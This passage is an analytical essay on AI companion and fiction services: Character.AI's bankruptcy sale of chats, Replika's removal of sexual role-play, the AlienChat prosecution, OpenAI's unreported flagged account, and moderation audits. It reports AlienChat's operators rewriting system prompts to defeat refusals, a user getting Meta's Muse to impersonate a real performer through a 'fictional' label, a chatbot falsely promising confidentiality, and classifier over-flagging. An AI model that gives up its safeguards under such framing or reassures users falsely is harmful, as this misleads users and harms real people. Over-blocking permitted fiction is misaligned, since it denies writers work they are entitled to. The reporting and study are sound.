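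The same filing quotes a chatbot that, when asked whether conversations were private, replied that it would not share them "without your explicit permission" and described itself as a "confidential space". No employee wrote that reply, and a court may well refuse to treat it as company policy. The model was probably staying in character, since a fictional confidant would plausibly promise secrecy. But users who ask about privacy usually want a fact about the service, and false reassurance encourages them to reveal more.

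The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia argued in November that state law bars the company from selling users' personal information, especially chats that people wrote as minors or that contain sensitive data. This is probably their best argument, because state law applies regardless of the company's policy. If the policy forbids the transfer, showing that the sale breaks state law would be enough to stop it. The attorneys general added that federal law bars companies from sharing the personal information of children under 13 without a parent's verified permission.

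When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, states raised a similar objection in *The States’ Objection to the Debtors’ Proposed Sale of Customers’ Assets* (State of Arizona et al., 2025). The judge approved a sale to a nonprofit led by the company's co-founder.

### A buyer with no duties to users

The attorneys general also objected to the terms for the buyer. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions for anyone who acquired the platform and its data. The company's draft contract, filed on 5 November, contained none of them.

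The signed contract of 16 November included assurances from the company about user consent, age checks and minors, but they expire when the sale closes, as Rijo reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026). The contract also required a court order that would transfer the chats without further consent and clear the buyer of liability for earlier conversations. The buyer accepted no privacy duties of its own. It would not have to honour requests to delete data, as the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) points out, and it could resell the data.

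In October Saubestre had expected the old privacy policy to bind any buyer until users agreed to a change. The contract would prevent that unless the judge adds such a duty, and it also bars the order from imposing anything the buyer hasn't accepted. If the judge insists, the buyer can presumably walk away, which gives the company and its creditors a reason to resist. Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), called bankruptcy a way to escape "all your privacy obligations free of charge", a remark repeated in EPIC's *AI Weekly*. That fairly describes the November contract, but it is an exaggeration in general because of the test in Section 363.

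### The privacy ombudsman

The court ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman after the US Trustee, and then the states, urged it to do so. The US Trustee chose Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert. Her job is to advise the court, independently of the company and the bidders, on how any sale would affect users' privacy, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026). Under Section 332 of the Bankruptcy Code, an ombudsman can tell the judge how users could lose or gain and suggest less harmful alternatives. She can't veto the sale, and the judge doesn't have to follow her advice.

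She also had only 19 days between her appointment on 18 November and the hearing. Jones (2026) argued in an opinion article, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, that the court should pause the sale of the data and the models until it knows how the company built them. But a bankrupt app may lose users and staff during a long pause, which could lower the price or even end the service.

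### Who the company's safeguards leave out

The company rejects the description of the deal as an auction of chats, and its announcement called the deal "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". It said that Smirks and Pangs will keep the service running and that user information moves with the platform so that people keep their characters and chat histories. For active users this is a good argument. Many people complained bitterly when a character's personality changed, and losing months of a story would probably upset them more than a new owner would.

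The argument is much weaker for people who have left. The service has only about 12 million monthly users worldwide, so at least nine million US accounts must be inactive in a given month. Saubestre thinks customers should at least have to opt in before their data goes to a buyer. The company could do this by holding back each person's chats until they log in and agree. This would take active users a few seconds and keep the chats of people who never came back out of the sale.

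The company also announced that it would not transfer under-18 users' accounts or data to Smirks and Pangs. This concedes one of the states' main demands, but the protection depends on how the company determines age, since a child who gave a false birth date may count as an adult.

The company may count users who have since turned 18 as adults. Everyone who was 17 when it barred minors from open-ended chat in November 2025 will be 18 when the sale closes. If the company goes by users' current age, the buyer will get their teenage chats, although the states' objection covers anything a user wrote as a minor. The company did not say in its announcement whether it goes by users' current age or their age when they wrote the chats, or what it will do with the records it holds back.

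Withholding chats does not affect models already trained on them. The company confirms in its documentation that it trains models on users' interactions, and Jones warns that people can sometimes recover personal information from a trained model. The states also asked the judge to exclude models trained on sensitive data. They cited earlier cases in which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, required companies to destroy models. In 2022, for example, WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo had to delete specified children's data and any models built on personal information collected from under-13s through the Kurbo programme.

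Such an order might be workable here, because the company told its buyer that it has records of where each model's training data came from. It has also been adapting freely available models, so it could make a replacement from a clean copy for much less than starting from scratch would cost. Users would then have to put up with another change in their characters.

### What less storage would have changed

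AI Dungeon's stories reached outsiders in 2021 through a security flaw and a contractor who broke the rules. Character.AI's chats could go to a new owner through a lawful, public court process. Good security and trustworthy staff don't protect users against such a transfer, and the company's promises about its own conduct may not bind the new owner.

Keeping less text would help. If the company had deleted chats after a year without a login, the dormant accounts would have been nearly empty by the time of the auction, and active users would have noticed nothing. With encryption like NovelAI's, the buyer could not have read the stored files, although a new owner could rewrite the software to capture the text the next time someone logged in. But stored chats can also be evidence of what a character told a child, so a company that erased them quickly would protect itself as well as its users.

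## Replika in 2023: sexual role-play removed overnight

In early February 2023 the US company Luka removed sexual role-play from its companion chatbot, Replika, for users worldwide without warning. Subscribers had paid for the feature, and some described the change as the loss of a partner. Seven weeks later Luka restored the feature, but only for people who had joined before 1 February.

### A character that users keep

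Luka launched Replika in 2017 (Insurance Journal, *Italy's Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika's Developer $5.6 Million*, 2025). Each user sets up one companion and talks to it, often for months. Basic conversation is free. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), the main research on the 2023 change, lists the paid version at $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life. Subscribers could choose the companion's role, such as friend, mentor, partner or spouse, and could role-play sex with it. About half of users were in a romantic relationship with their companion.

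A new filter on Replika changes the one character the user came to talk to, and the user has no plot to steer elsewhere and no other characters to turn to. In AI Dungeon, a player whose scene is blocked loses a paragraph and can write around it.

Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, proposes that after a long shared history, a person may stop thinking of "an AI" and start thinking of "this AI". When it changes, the person judges whether it is still the same one, and some features matter much more than others in that judgment. Ru wrote the theory for robots with bodies, and nobody has tested it directly. If the theory holds for chatbots, a ban on flirting could make a companion set up as a wife unrecognisable but would barely change one set up as a mentor.

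### The order, the removal and the reversal

On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to immediately stop processing the data of users in Italy. The order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), applies only to Italy and does not require Luka to remove sexual content. Luka blocked access from Italy, which was enough to comply.

De Freitas and colleagues describe the worldwide removal as Luka's response to the order and date it to 3 February. Companions that had joined in sexual role-play the day before now answered "let's change the subject". Users didn't know why this was happening or how long it would last. Moderators of Replika's Reddit forums posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

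The wording of that reply probably made things worse. In AI Dungeon, a pop-up tells the player that the company's filter was triggered, but Replika delivered the refusal as a line of the companion's dialogue. Users could easily take it as the companion's decision, and some wrote of sudden "sexual rejection". Luka later told the Garante that its filters for harmful material, such as talk of self-harm, work similarly, by prompting the model to change the topic or offer help.

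On 24 March Luka let people who had signed up before 1 February return to their earlier companions, with sexual role-play included. The chief executive said the only way to make up for the loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were".

The cut-off date is one day before the Italian order. Luka may have picked the first of the month for convenience, or it may have begun the change before the order arrived. If it had already begun, the order explains less of the change than De Freitas and colleagues suppose.

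### What users posted

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote in January and February 2023 on Reddit forums whose names included "replika". One classifier labelled each post's tone and another labelled its emotion. A dictionary search identified posts that mentioned mental health problems.

| | Before 3 February | From 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
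| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |

People posted far more, which raised every count, so the share of negative posts is a better measure. It rose from about 25% to 38%. The researchers found no such rise in the same weeks of 2022 or in the weeks around a different Replika update in June 2023, so season and ordinary complaints about updates are poor explanations.

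The emotion labels are less reliable. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the classifier had marked as sad and found that 65 plainly expressed sadness and 40 tied it to the total loss of the companion. Posts marked as joyful also increased after the removal, but many of these were sarcasm, old memories or tips for getting round the filter.

The posts can't show how many users grieved. The sample covered about 0.15% of Replika's roughly 2.5 million active users, and someone who didn't mind the change had little reason to post. The study also compares two sets of posts that different people may have written. The researchers concede that this part of their work can't establish cause. News of the Italian order broke at the same time, and Luka may have adjusted its filters several times that month.

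The team has since published a longer version, which *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) summarises for Harvard's news site. It covers 54,861 posts about Replika and ChatGPT, whose maker replaced a warm model with a cooler one in August 2025. According to Boles, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. The starting figure for Replika is about half of what the earlier paper's daily averages imply, so the size of the jump is uncertain, although both versions end at 38%. Among Replika posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about a fifth also mentioned mental health.

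Boles links the stronger reaction on Replika to the app's focus on intimacy. The lack of warning may also have contributed, since OpenAI had announced its change beforehand and Luka had not. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people who were told in advance that an AI interaction would end felt less loss, especially if they were strongly attached.

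Do and colleagues also looked at Reddit posts from around the time of 30 changes to companion services between 2023 and 2026. Anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal language rose when a change took effect, and several of these rose more when the change removed whatever had sustained the user's relationship with the companion. Apart from shutdowns and complete losses of access, they included only changes that had provoked a documented backlash. Their averages therefore describe changes that went badly, and a typical filter update may cause much less distress.

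### Experiments on a changed companion

De Freitas and colleagues also ran surveys and experiments, because they couldn't use forum posts to separate the effect of the change from the effects of other events that month. In one survey, 101 Replika users from Reddit rated how close they felt to various people and products, how satisfied they were with them, and how supported they felt by them. The companion scored above a close friend on all three measures and below only a close family member.

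In another study, 120 users imagined losing various things for good and rated their reactions on a 100-point scale. Mourning averaged 64 for the companion, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. Disappointment averaged about 75 for both the companion and a favourite app. This is good evidence that users who talk about loss mean more than consumer annoyance, at least among people who answer surveys in Replika's own communities.

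The first experiment used a broader group, 320 users of various companion apps. Most thought of the companion as a friend, and 77% didn't pay. Half imagined an update that left the companion the same, and half imagined one that made it turn cold and reject attempts to spend time together. Within each half, some also read that the company would let users go back to the old version. The table gives the average mourning score.

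| Imagined update | No way back | Option to return to the old version |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

Mourning rose by 42 points when a companion turned cold and users couldn't return to the earlier version, but by 23 points when they were offered that option. The offer also doubled the small amount of mourning among people whose companion hadn't changed, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden difference.

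The researchers also asked whether the companion still seemed to be the same one and whether participants would value the app less. In their statistical model, the sense that the original was gone accounted for a 31-point rise in mourning and a 37-point rise in devaluation. The model assumes that this sense came before the mourning and devaluation, but participants answered all the questions on one page, so someone upset about the change may have rated everything badly at once.

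A second experiment, with 302 users, tested reactions to improvements. Mourning averaged 14 for an unchanged companion, 21 for one that had become better at language, and 40 for one that could now talk to thousands of people and was in love with over 600 of them. Participants agreed that both updates made the companion more capable, so a company that judges an update by technical quality alone could miss this reaction.

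All of this concerns an imagined change, and people often predict their own feelings badly. Coldness is also a broader change than refusing sexual role-play, though in a supplementary experiment users judged the two similarly serious, and both worse than losing the companion's facial expressions. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review by relationship researchers, describes a survey that the same team ran soon after the actual removal. Users who felt that their companion had become someone else reported more mourning and worse mental health. This is only a correlation, and people already in distress may have been quicker to feel that way.

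"Mourning" here means a score on a questionnaire. Dolan (2026), *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a review of 12 studies that concluded people form meaningful bonds with chatbots, but that nobody has yet shown these bonds to be true psychological attachment or a distinct addiction. Users can be badly hurt even if their bond meets neither definition.

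### What the regulator objected to

The Garante acted after journalists had tested the app. Replika asked new users for a name, email address and gender, but not for proof of age. Even when users said they were children, the app did not block the conversation, and its replies were "utterly inappropriate" for children. App stores rated Replika for people over 17, while its own terms allowed teenagers with a parent's permission. The Garante also noted reviews in which users complained of inappropriate sexual content, though some subscribers would soon mourn its removal.

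The order rests partly on data protection law. Under Italian law a child can't enter into a contract of this kind, so Luka couldn't rely on one to process a child's data. The Garante was also worried about emotionally fragile people of any age, because Replika promises to improve its users' mood. De Freitas and colleagues describe typical users as people with few offline friends, often going through a hard time. Suddenly removing sexual role-play would be most likely to hurt people like these.

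In June 2023 the Garante suspended its order on condition that Luka put an age question on every sign-up page, stop refused children from trying another birth date, and submit a plan for keeping minors out. But in April 2025 the Garante still found gaps (*Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025*). The waiting period after a refusal was easy to avoid. Users could change their birth date after signing up without any check, and the software reacted to a user being underage only when the user said so unambiguously.

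The Garante's press release *AI* (2025) announced a €5 million fine against Luka on 19 May 2025. The Garante found that, as of 2 February 2023, Luka had an inadequate privacy policy, had not identified a legal basis for its data processing, and did not check users' ages. Sexual content was not one of the offences, and an appeal was pending when the Garante published the decision. Lincoln Daily News' *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data* put Replika's revenue at about $2 million a month, so the fine was less than three months' revenue at the 2023 rate.

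Luka argued that its mobile app already had an age gate and that a paywall kept children away from adult content. The Garante found no age checks. A paywall keeps out some children, but it doesn't establish anyone's age. *Replika in the Metaverse* also questions whose interests a companion serves when users must pay to unlock its romantic side.

The removal was a poor answer to the Garante's complaint. A child could still sign up and talk for hours to a companion that never mentioned sex, and Luka would still be processing that child's data without a legal basis. The Garante wanted age checks, which might have spared adult subscribers the loss of sexual role-play. Age checks also have drawbacks, as adults on Character.AI later found.

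### A feature for earlier users only

Luka used sign-up dates to restore sexual role-play only to users who had lost it. Other fiction services compromised differently. Latitude lets each player choose a limit, and Character.AI divided its users by age. Replika users who joined in April 2023 had lost nothing, because their companions had never offered sexual role-play, while those who had joined in 2021 got back the companions they knew.

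The arrangement also lets a company phase out a feature without another sudden break, because the group with access can only shrink and newcomers know the limits from the start. However, the company has to keep the old version running for years, and newcomers can't have the feature even if they are adults willing to pay.

Restoring sexual role-play only to earlier users ignored the regulator's concern. According to the Garante's findings, Luka checked nobody's age when those users joined, so any child among them who had managed to subscribe would have got the feature back too. Newcomers, who had to give a birth date, did not get it. Luka could have fixed this by asking earlier users to prove their age before restoring their companions.

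Users in Italy were affected most, losing access to their companions entirely in February. Luka was still blocking the service there when it restored sexual role-play elsewhere. In June 2023 it promised the Garante that a reopened Italian service would offer romance to paying users but no sexual conversation, and that the payment card would serve as an extra age check. Long-time subscribers in Italy would therefore face the same restrictions as new ones.

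## Private role-play and people outside it: AlienChat, a flagged ChatGPT account and Meta's Muse

Later cases have tested the argument AI Dungeon players made in 2021 that a private story concerns only its writer. In China, two people received prison sentences over sexual role-play that users of their app wrote privately. In Canada, a person killed eight people eight months after OpenAI flagged their violent ChatGPT conversations. In the United States, Meta's assistant Muse impersonated a real performer in sexual scenes with a user who was secretly that performer, testing what it would do.

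### AlienChat: private chats as obscene material

A Shanghai company launched the companion app AlienChat in mid-2023. It ran on a language model from outside China and offered young people intimacy and emotional support. After users reported the app, police arrested its developer and its operator in April 2024 and the service stopped. By then it had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of whom had paid a total of more than 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000), according to Cao (2026), in *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk*.

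The Xuhui District court in Shanghai found that AlienChat's operators had removed the model's limits. They kept rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every message, until the model would keep producing sexual text that its training should have made it refuse. In September 2025 the court sentenced one defendant to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months for producing obscene material for profit.

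Police examiners read 12,495 chats from 150 randomly chosen paying users and judged 3,618 of the chats (29%) obscene, according to the *Yangtse Evening Post* (2026). The obscene chats came from 141 of the 150 users. At that rate, the operators would have found such material in almost any paying account they opened. The sample left out the 92,000 people who never paid, who may have used the app differently. The users faced no charges, but the examiners had read their role-play as evidence.

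The defence disputed the purpose of the edits. Zhou Xiaoyang, a lawyer for one defendant, said his client wanted a companion that better met users' emotional needs, and that the foreign models of the time tended to produce sexual replies anyway, as the South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026) reports. His second claim challenges a finding central to the conviction, that the model would not have kept producing such text without the edits. If Zhou is right, the defendants' fault was failing to add a filter, which is much less serious than building a service to produce pornography. But he also said the prompt told the model to expect explicit sexual content, which is hard to explain as a wish for better emotional support.

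Like the AI Dungeon players, Zhou also questioned whether the chats had harmed anyone, since they were one-to-one, nobody shared them, and the users had steered them towards sex. Xu Hao, a Beijing lawyer, replies in Cao's article that the platform is public even if each chat looks private, and that unchecked content can harm users, especially minors. The point about minors is good, but it supports age checks more directly than it supports limits on what adults write. Zhu Wei, a law professor, argues that sexual talk stops being private once an uncontrolled business amplifies it for profit. That explains why the state may regulate the business, but it doesn't show that the conversation harms an adult who wanted it.

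The courts also had to decide who had written the text. Yan Erpeng, another law professor, argued that the developers had at most helped users to generate it, and that punishing the helpers is questionable when the users are not prosecuted. A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, rejected a similar defence from six people who had run a paid chatbot that wrote sexual text and made matching pictures (*Legal Daily*, 2026). It held that the defendants were the producers, because users only chose characters and typed commands inside a framework that the defendants had built and controlled. Latitude did the opposite in 2021, when it banned players for sentences its model had written. Neither approach fits a text that two parties wrote together, but the Chinese one at least puts responsibility on the party that can change the system.

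The offence in the AlienChat case changed at each stage. Police detained a defendant for producing obscene material, prosecutors charged distribution, and the trial court convicted for production. *The Beijing News* (2026) reports that the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court gave its final ruling on 3 December 2026, upholding both sentences but changing the offence to producing and distributing. The first reports came from a defendant's family and from Zhou, and did not include the court's reasons for the change.

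Distribution is an odd description of what AlienChat did, because each chat had a single reader who had also helped to write it, whereas an obscene novel is one text with many readers. If the sample is typical, AlienChat's paying users had more than half a million obscene chats. The ruling seems to mean that a service in China can be a distributor just by sending an obscene reply to the person who asked for it, even if users have no way to share their stories.

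Counting items also makes an AI service look worse than a publisher of similar reach. Zhu Zhanglin, the judge in the Yuyao case, said sentencing should allow for this, because one click can produce a large batch. She also said it should distinguish closed conversations from public distribution. Her court had counted 370,000 still pictures and 6,000 animated ones, and sentenced the six defendants to between three years one month and three years ten months. The longer sentence in the AlienChat case was for text alone, though the app had also earned about twenty times as much.

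Since the arrests, some Chinese developers have lengthened their lists of sensitive words and invited users to test their filters. Developers can go to prison for what a filter misses but lose little when it blocks something by mistake, so they have a strong incentive to set the threshold for blocking very low.

### The account that OpenAI banned

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, and then died by suicide. Six of the victims were under 14, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic.

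In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account for conversations describing scenarios of gun violence. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a law firm's summary of reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, says that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the account. Some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account.

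OpenAI's rule was to refer a user to the police only when it saw an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy said the company had not identified credible and imminent planning (O'Leary, 2026). The letter also says that OpenAI had since made the rule more flexible, because a person may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new rule, OpenAI would have referred the account.

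According to the letter, this work began several months earlier, so OpenAI was apparently rethinking its rule before the shooting. It evidently did not review the accounts it had already banned. Evan Solomon, the minister, later said that the company would review old cases under the new rule and report them where necessary, but BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that OpenAI did not confirm this to the publication.

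The ban did not end the shooter's use of ChatGPT either. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it found the shooter's second account only after the shooter's name became public. If a company bans someone without telling anyone else, their next conversation lacks the history that would make it look worrying, unless the company links the two accounts. OpenAI promised better detection of returning users, a direct contact for the Canadian police, and regular reviews of its automated thresholds. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*.

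In early December 2026 a California judge ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations in lawsuits by victims, families and the government of British Columbia, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The conversations should show whether the reviewers were looking at a story, a fantasy or preparation, which the public descriptions leave open.

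### Telling a scene from a plan

OpenAI's older test in effect measured how complete a plan was, and fiction scores high on that measure. The earlier story about Ines, the smuggler, has a target (the harbour guard), a means (the knife) and a time, because a scene needs all three. A person who intends to hurt someone may mention none of them and write only about being angry and wanting it to be over.

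Connections to the writer's own life are better evidence. A reviewer might worry if the school in the story shares its name with a real school nearby, if the user asks practical questions that the scene doesn't need answered, or if the user repeats the same attack night after night with no plot around it. But novelists set books in their home towns and do research, and some users ask for variations on one scene for months.

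A reviewer can therefore rarely decide from the flagged passage alone and has to read the surrounding text, perhaps over many conversations. Latitude's moderators worked this way in 2021. To take more care not to report an innocent writer, a company has to read more of that writer's private text.

### What reporting every flag would mean

Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, and in a year 50 of them write to it about violence while planning a killing. An automatic system flags 90% of them and one in 1,000 of everyone else, including novelists, players of war games and people upset by the news. The company could report every flagged user, or have staff filter the flags first under a loose or a strict rule. In the table, staff pass on 80% of the flagged planners and 1% of the other flagged users under the loose rule, and 20% and 0.04% under the strict rule.

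| What the company reports | Planners reported | Planners not reported | Other people reported | Reports that concern a planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every flagged account | 45 | 5 | 500,000 | 1 in 11,100 |
| Accounts that meet a loose rule | 36 | 14 | 5,000 | 1 in 140 |
| Accounts that meet a strict rule | 9 | 41 | 200 | 1 in 23 |

All the rates are invented, but the pattern would survive large changes to them.

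In the first row, if the police spend two hours on each report, finding one planner takes about 22,000 hours, or around twelve years of one officer's work. Many people would think that worthwhile to prevent a shooting like the one at Tumbler Ridge. The stronger objections are that two hours may not be enough to recognise a planner among 11,000 people, and that the police would visit the other 11,099 because of something they wrote in private. Some of them would be survivors writing about violence they had suffered. Others would stop writing or move to a service where nobody checks.

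This argument shows that companies shouldn't have to report every flag, but it doesn't justify OpenAI's decision not to report the account in June 2025. A dozen people had examined that account, and some of them wanted to refer it to the police. The share of real planners among such accounts must be far higher than in the first row, and OpenAI could have reported all of them without sending the police large numbers of reports about novelists.

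It is unclear whether the current rule strikes a better balance. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no baseline for its quarterly figure of over 200 police referrals. Without the number of accounts reviewed, or of referrals that turned out to matter, the figure is consistent with any row of the table. It does show that OpenAI now volunteers information quite often, since by its own count governments made only 146 requests for users' content, plus 28 emergency requests, in the whole first half of the year. Soon after the shooting, Geist (2026) argued in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that companies should be more open about how they handle these cases instead of making more reports to the police, and the missing baseline supports his argument.

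OpenAI has also begun to limit what ChatGPT writes. Rijo reports that the company can end chats that fixate on violence, and that ChatGPT will withhold practical details about weapons from teenagers even when they show no violent intent. A limit like this doesn't require judging the writer or sending anyone's text to the police. A 16-year-old's war story will be vaguer about rifles, but that seems a small loss compared with the alternatives.

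### Muse and a character with a real person's name

Vanniall, an adult performer in New York, had heard from fans that they used chatbots to practise talking to her. *No One Is Like This* (Cole, 2026) describes how she tested Meta's assistant, Muse. She posed as one of her own fans, preparing to meet her at a convention, and asked Muse to play her.

Muse at first refused to play her as someone who never says no. When the supposed fan suggested that it infer from her professional work what she would agree to, it replied, "Her work boundaries aren't personal consent to this roleplay." But it was willing to create a "fictional" character identical to her, and with light prompting the conversation became an explicit role-play in which the character welcomed every advance.

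The scene resembled something that had happened to Vanniall at a real convention, where a drunk fan gripped her, tried to pull her towards the bathrooms and let go only when she mentioned security. She tested whether Muse would stop a fan who acted like that, and it encouraged him. Her test shows that this can happen but not how often, since she was looking for a failure.

Nobody can wrong Ines by writing a scene about her, but Vanniall can refuse to take part in one, and a character who always agrees on her behalf overrides her refusal. It is less clear whether that matters when only one person reads the result. People have always had private fantasies about real people, and some have written them in diaries. Few people would want a law or a filter to control what goes in a diary.

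Unlike a diary, Muse is provided by a company and answers back, so a fan can use it to rehearse with a double of Vanniall. Muse had readily summarised her public career, including her complaint that Meta lets its assistant talk about sex while restricting performers like her. A fan who has practised with a double that always gives in may then meet Vanniall herself, who will not. This fear is plausible, though a test of Muse can't show whether role-play changes how fans behave.

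The "fictional" label changed only the description of the character, which was apparently what Muse's rule depended on. The character was still indistinguishable from her, and the fan still believed he was practising for her, so the label fixed nothing she had objected to.

A rule based on resemblance would be harder to evade, but it would also block satire and novels about historical figures. Blocking only sexual scenes with an identifiable living person who has not agreed to them would spare most of these works. Even that rule would protect famous people best, because a model can recognise a performer with more than 100,000 Instagram followers but not a user's classmate or former girlfriend. If the user gives her an invented name, the filter has nothing to detect.

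### Written fiction in American, British and Chinese law

US federal law defines child pornography as a visual depiction, and a separate statute covers obscene drawings and cartoons of children. A written story falls outside both, but it can still break the older obscenity laws, because the Supreme Court held in 1973 that words alone can be obscene. Prosecutions over text are rare, but in 2008 a Pennsylvania woman pleaded guilty to obscenity charges over stories about child abuse on her subscription website.

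The American reporting duty follows a similar line. A service that knows of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it and keep what it reported for a year. Since 2024 the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and online enticement of children. An invented story does not normally trigger it, but a chat in which an adult describes approaching a real child might. The law does not require services to search for violations, so a company that can't read its users' stories will seldom have anything to report. The duty also doesn't cover planned shootings, so OpenAI could apply its own rule in June 2025.

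Real adults have little legal protection against text written about them. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including images made with AI. It would cover a fake nude picture of Vanniall that someone posted, but not a written scene about her. Defamation law would not help her much either, because the fan knows the scene is fiction.

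British law on indecent photographs and prohibited images of children also leaves out prose, but the Obscene Publications Act 1959 covers anything, including prose, that tends to "deprave and corrupt" its likely readers. In 2009 prosecutors abandoned a case under the Act against a man who had posted a violent sexual story about the members of the pop group Girls Aloud. In 2012 the Court of Appeal held that an obscene online chat with one other person could count as publication, which is close to the Shanghai court's apparent view of distribution.

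The Online Safety Act 2023 added duties for services where users can see each other's content. It also provided for reports of child sexual exploitation to the National Crime Agency once further regulations were in place. As passed, the Act applies more clearly to AI Dungeon's published stories than to a private exchange with a model. Its age-check rules for services that publish their own pornography exempt text-only material.

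China distinguishes much less between words and pictures. Besides the AlienChat ruling, a Chinese court sentenced a defendant to ten months for selling pornographic novels written with AI, according to King of Computer Media's *China’s first case of using AI to write pornographic novels for profit* (2025). The Criminal Law exempts works of artistic value that contain erotic content, but a private chat with a companion app is unlikely to qualify.

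Chinese services also have to watch for forbidden text, and standards from November 2025 require filters. Rules on generative AI from 2023 bar providers from producing pornographic or violent content, and the AlienChat court faulted the defendants for skipping a security assessment and failing to file with the authorities. Separate rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, according to the law firm Han Kun (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* that these rules led ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to withdraw companion apps.

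Under the 2023 rules, a provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report it to the authorities. If the provider finds a user doing something illegal with the service, it must keep the records and report that as well. An American company that held AlienChat's chats between adults and invented characters would not have to report any of them.

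## Experiments that ran filters on published fiction

Companies that run fiction services rarely publish how often their filters block permitted text. Outside researchers have estimated the rate by running similar filters on television scripts and film plots, which already carry an age rating. In one study, OpenAI's classifier flagged 69% of real television scripts. In another, it wrongly flagged about 3% of the permitted texts in a collection made up largely of film and television plots. The results differ partly because the studies used different texts and partly because they defined an error differently.

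### Television scripts and OpenAI's classifier

Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, tested whether ChatGPT would write popular television. They used 1,392 episodes from the first seasons of 100 of the most-watched shows in the United States. For each episode they collected up to three summaries: a sentence or two, a Wikipedia synopsis, and in 528 cases a scene-by-scene account. They replaced the characters' names with labels such as "Character A" to keep the models from relying on recall of the episode.

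GPT-3.5 then wrote two scripts from each summary and GPT-4 wrote one, for a total of nearly 10,000. The researchers also found 81 real scripts online, mostly for pilot episodes, and ran all the scripts through the version of OpenAI's moderation classifier then in use. The classifier sometimes gave different answers for the same text, so they submitted each generated script 20 times and each real one 60 times.

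The filter flagged 69.1% of the real scripts but far fewer of the generated ones, at 18.6% for GPT-3.5 and 17.2% for GPT-4. It flagged at least one GPT-3.5 script for 96% of the shows.

The real scripts were far longer, which may explain much of the difference. They averaged 11,728 words, against 576 for scripts written with the chosen prompt in a pilot test. If each 576-word passage had an independent 18.6% chance of being flagged, and one flagged passage were enough to flag the script, a text 20 times as long would be flagged 98% of the time. The comparison is rough because the classifier scores a script as a whole, but length alone could produce a gap at least this large. A turn on a fiction service is much closer in length to the generated scripts, so the 69% rate is weak evidence of how often a turn would be flagged.

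Violence was the main reason for flags. The classifier flagged more than 45% of the generated scripts for *Luke Cage*, *Daredevil*, *Gotham*, *Game of Thrones* and *Arrow*. With age rating and other genres held constant, drama and animation each raised the chance of a flag by about 25 percentage points, science fiction by 23, horror by 22, crime by 17 and fantasy by 12. Mystery lowered it by 8. The increase for animation came from harassment scores, and the animated shows on the list included *South Park* and *The Simpsons*.

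Romance made no difference, probably because the models wrote tame love scenes. The real scripts scored much higher for sexual content than the generated ones. GPT-4 also left things out. The classifier flagged the scripts it wrote from scene-by-scene summaries less often than the summaries themselves, and some of those scripts contained an apology for not writing the scene. An audit of the filter alone can't detect these omissions.

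Mahomed and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT would block much of mainstream television, but their data support a weaker claim, because a flag meant only that OpenAI's classifier had scored the text above a threshold. At the time, ChatGPT hid some flagged text and covered the rest with a warning that the user could click past. Developers who used the model directly always received the text.

The figures are also out of date. OpenAI has since replaced both language models, and it replaced the classifier within weeks of the audit. The researchers' first tests of the new classifier gave noticeably different results, and they could no longer run the old one.

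### When a flag is an error

The false-positive rate is the share of permitted texts that the filter flags:

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{\text{permitted texts flagged}}{\text{all permitted texts}}.$$

Both numbers depend on what the service permits, so Mahomed and colleagues' results for real scripts can yield several false positive rates. If a service for adults permits anything that a broadcaster has shown, every flag is an error and the rate is 69%. If a service for children permits only scripts rated TV-PG, the rate is 50%. The classifier also flagged 71% of the scripts rated TV-14, but those flags are correct on the children's service.

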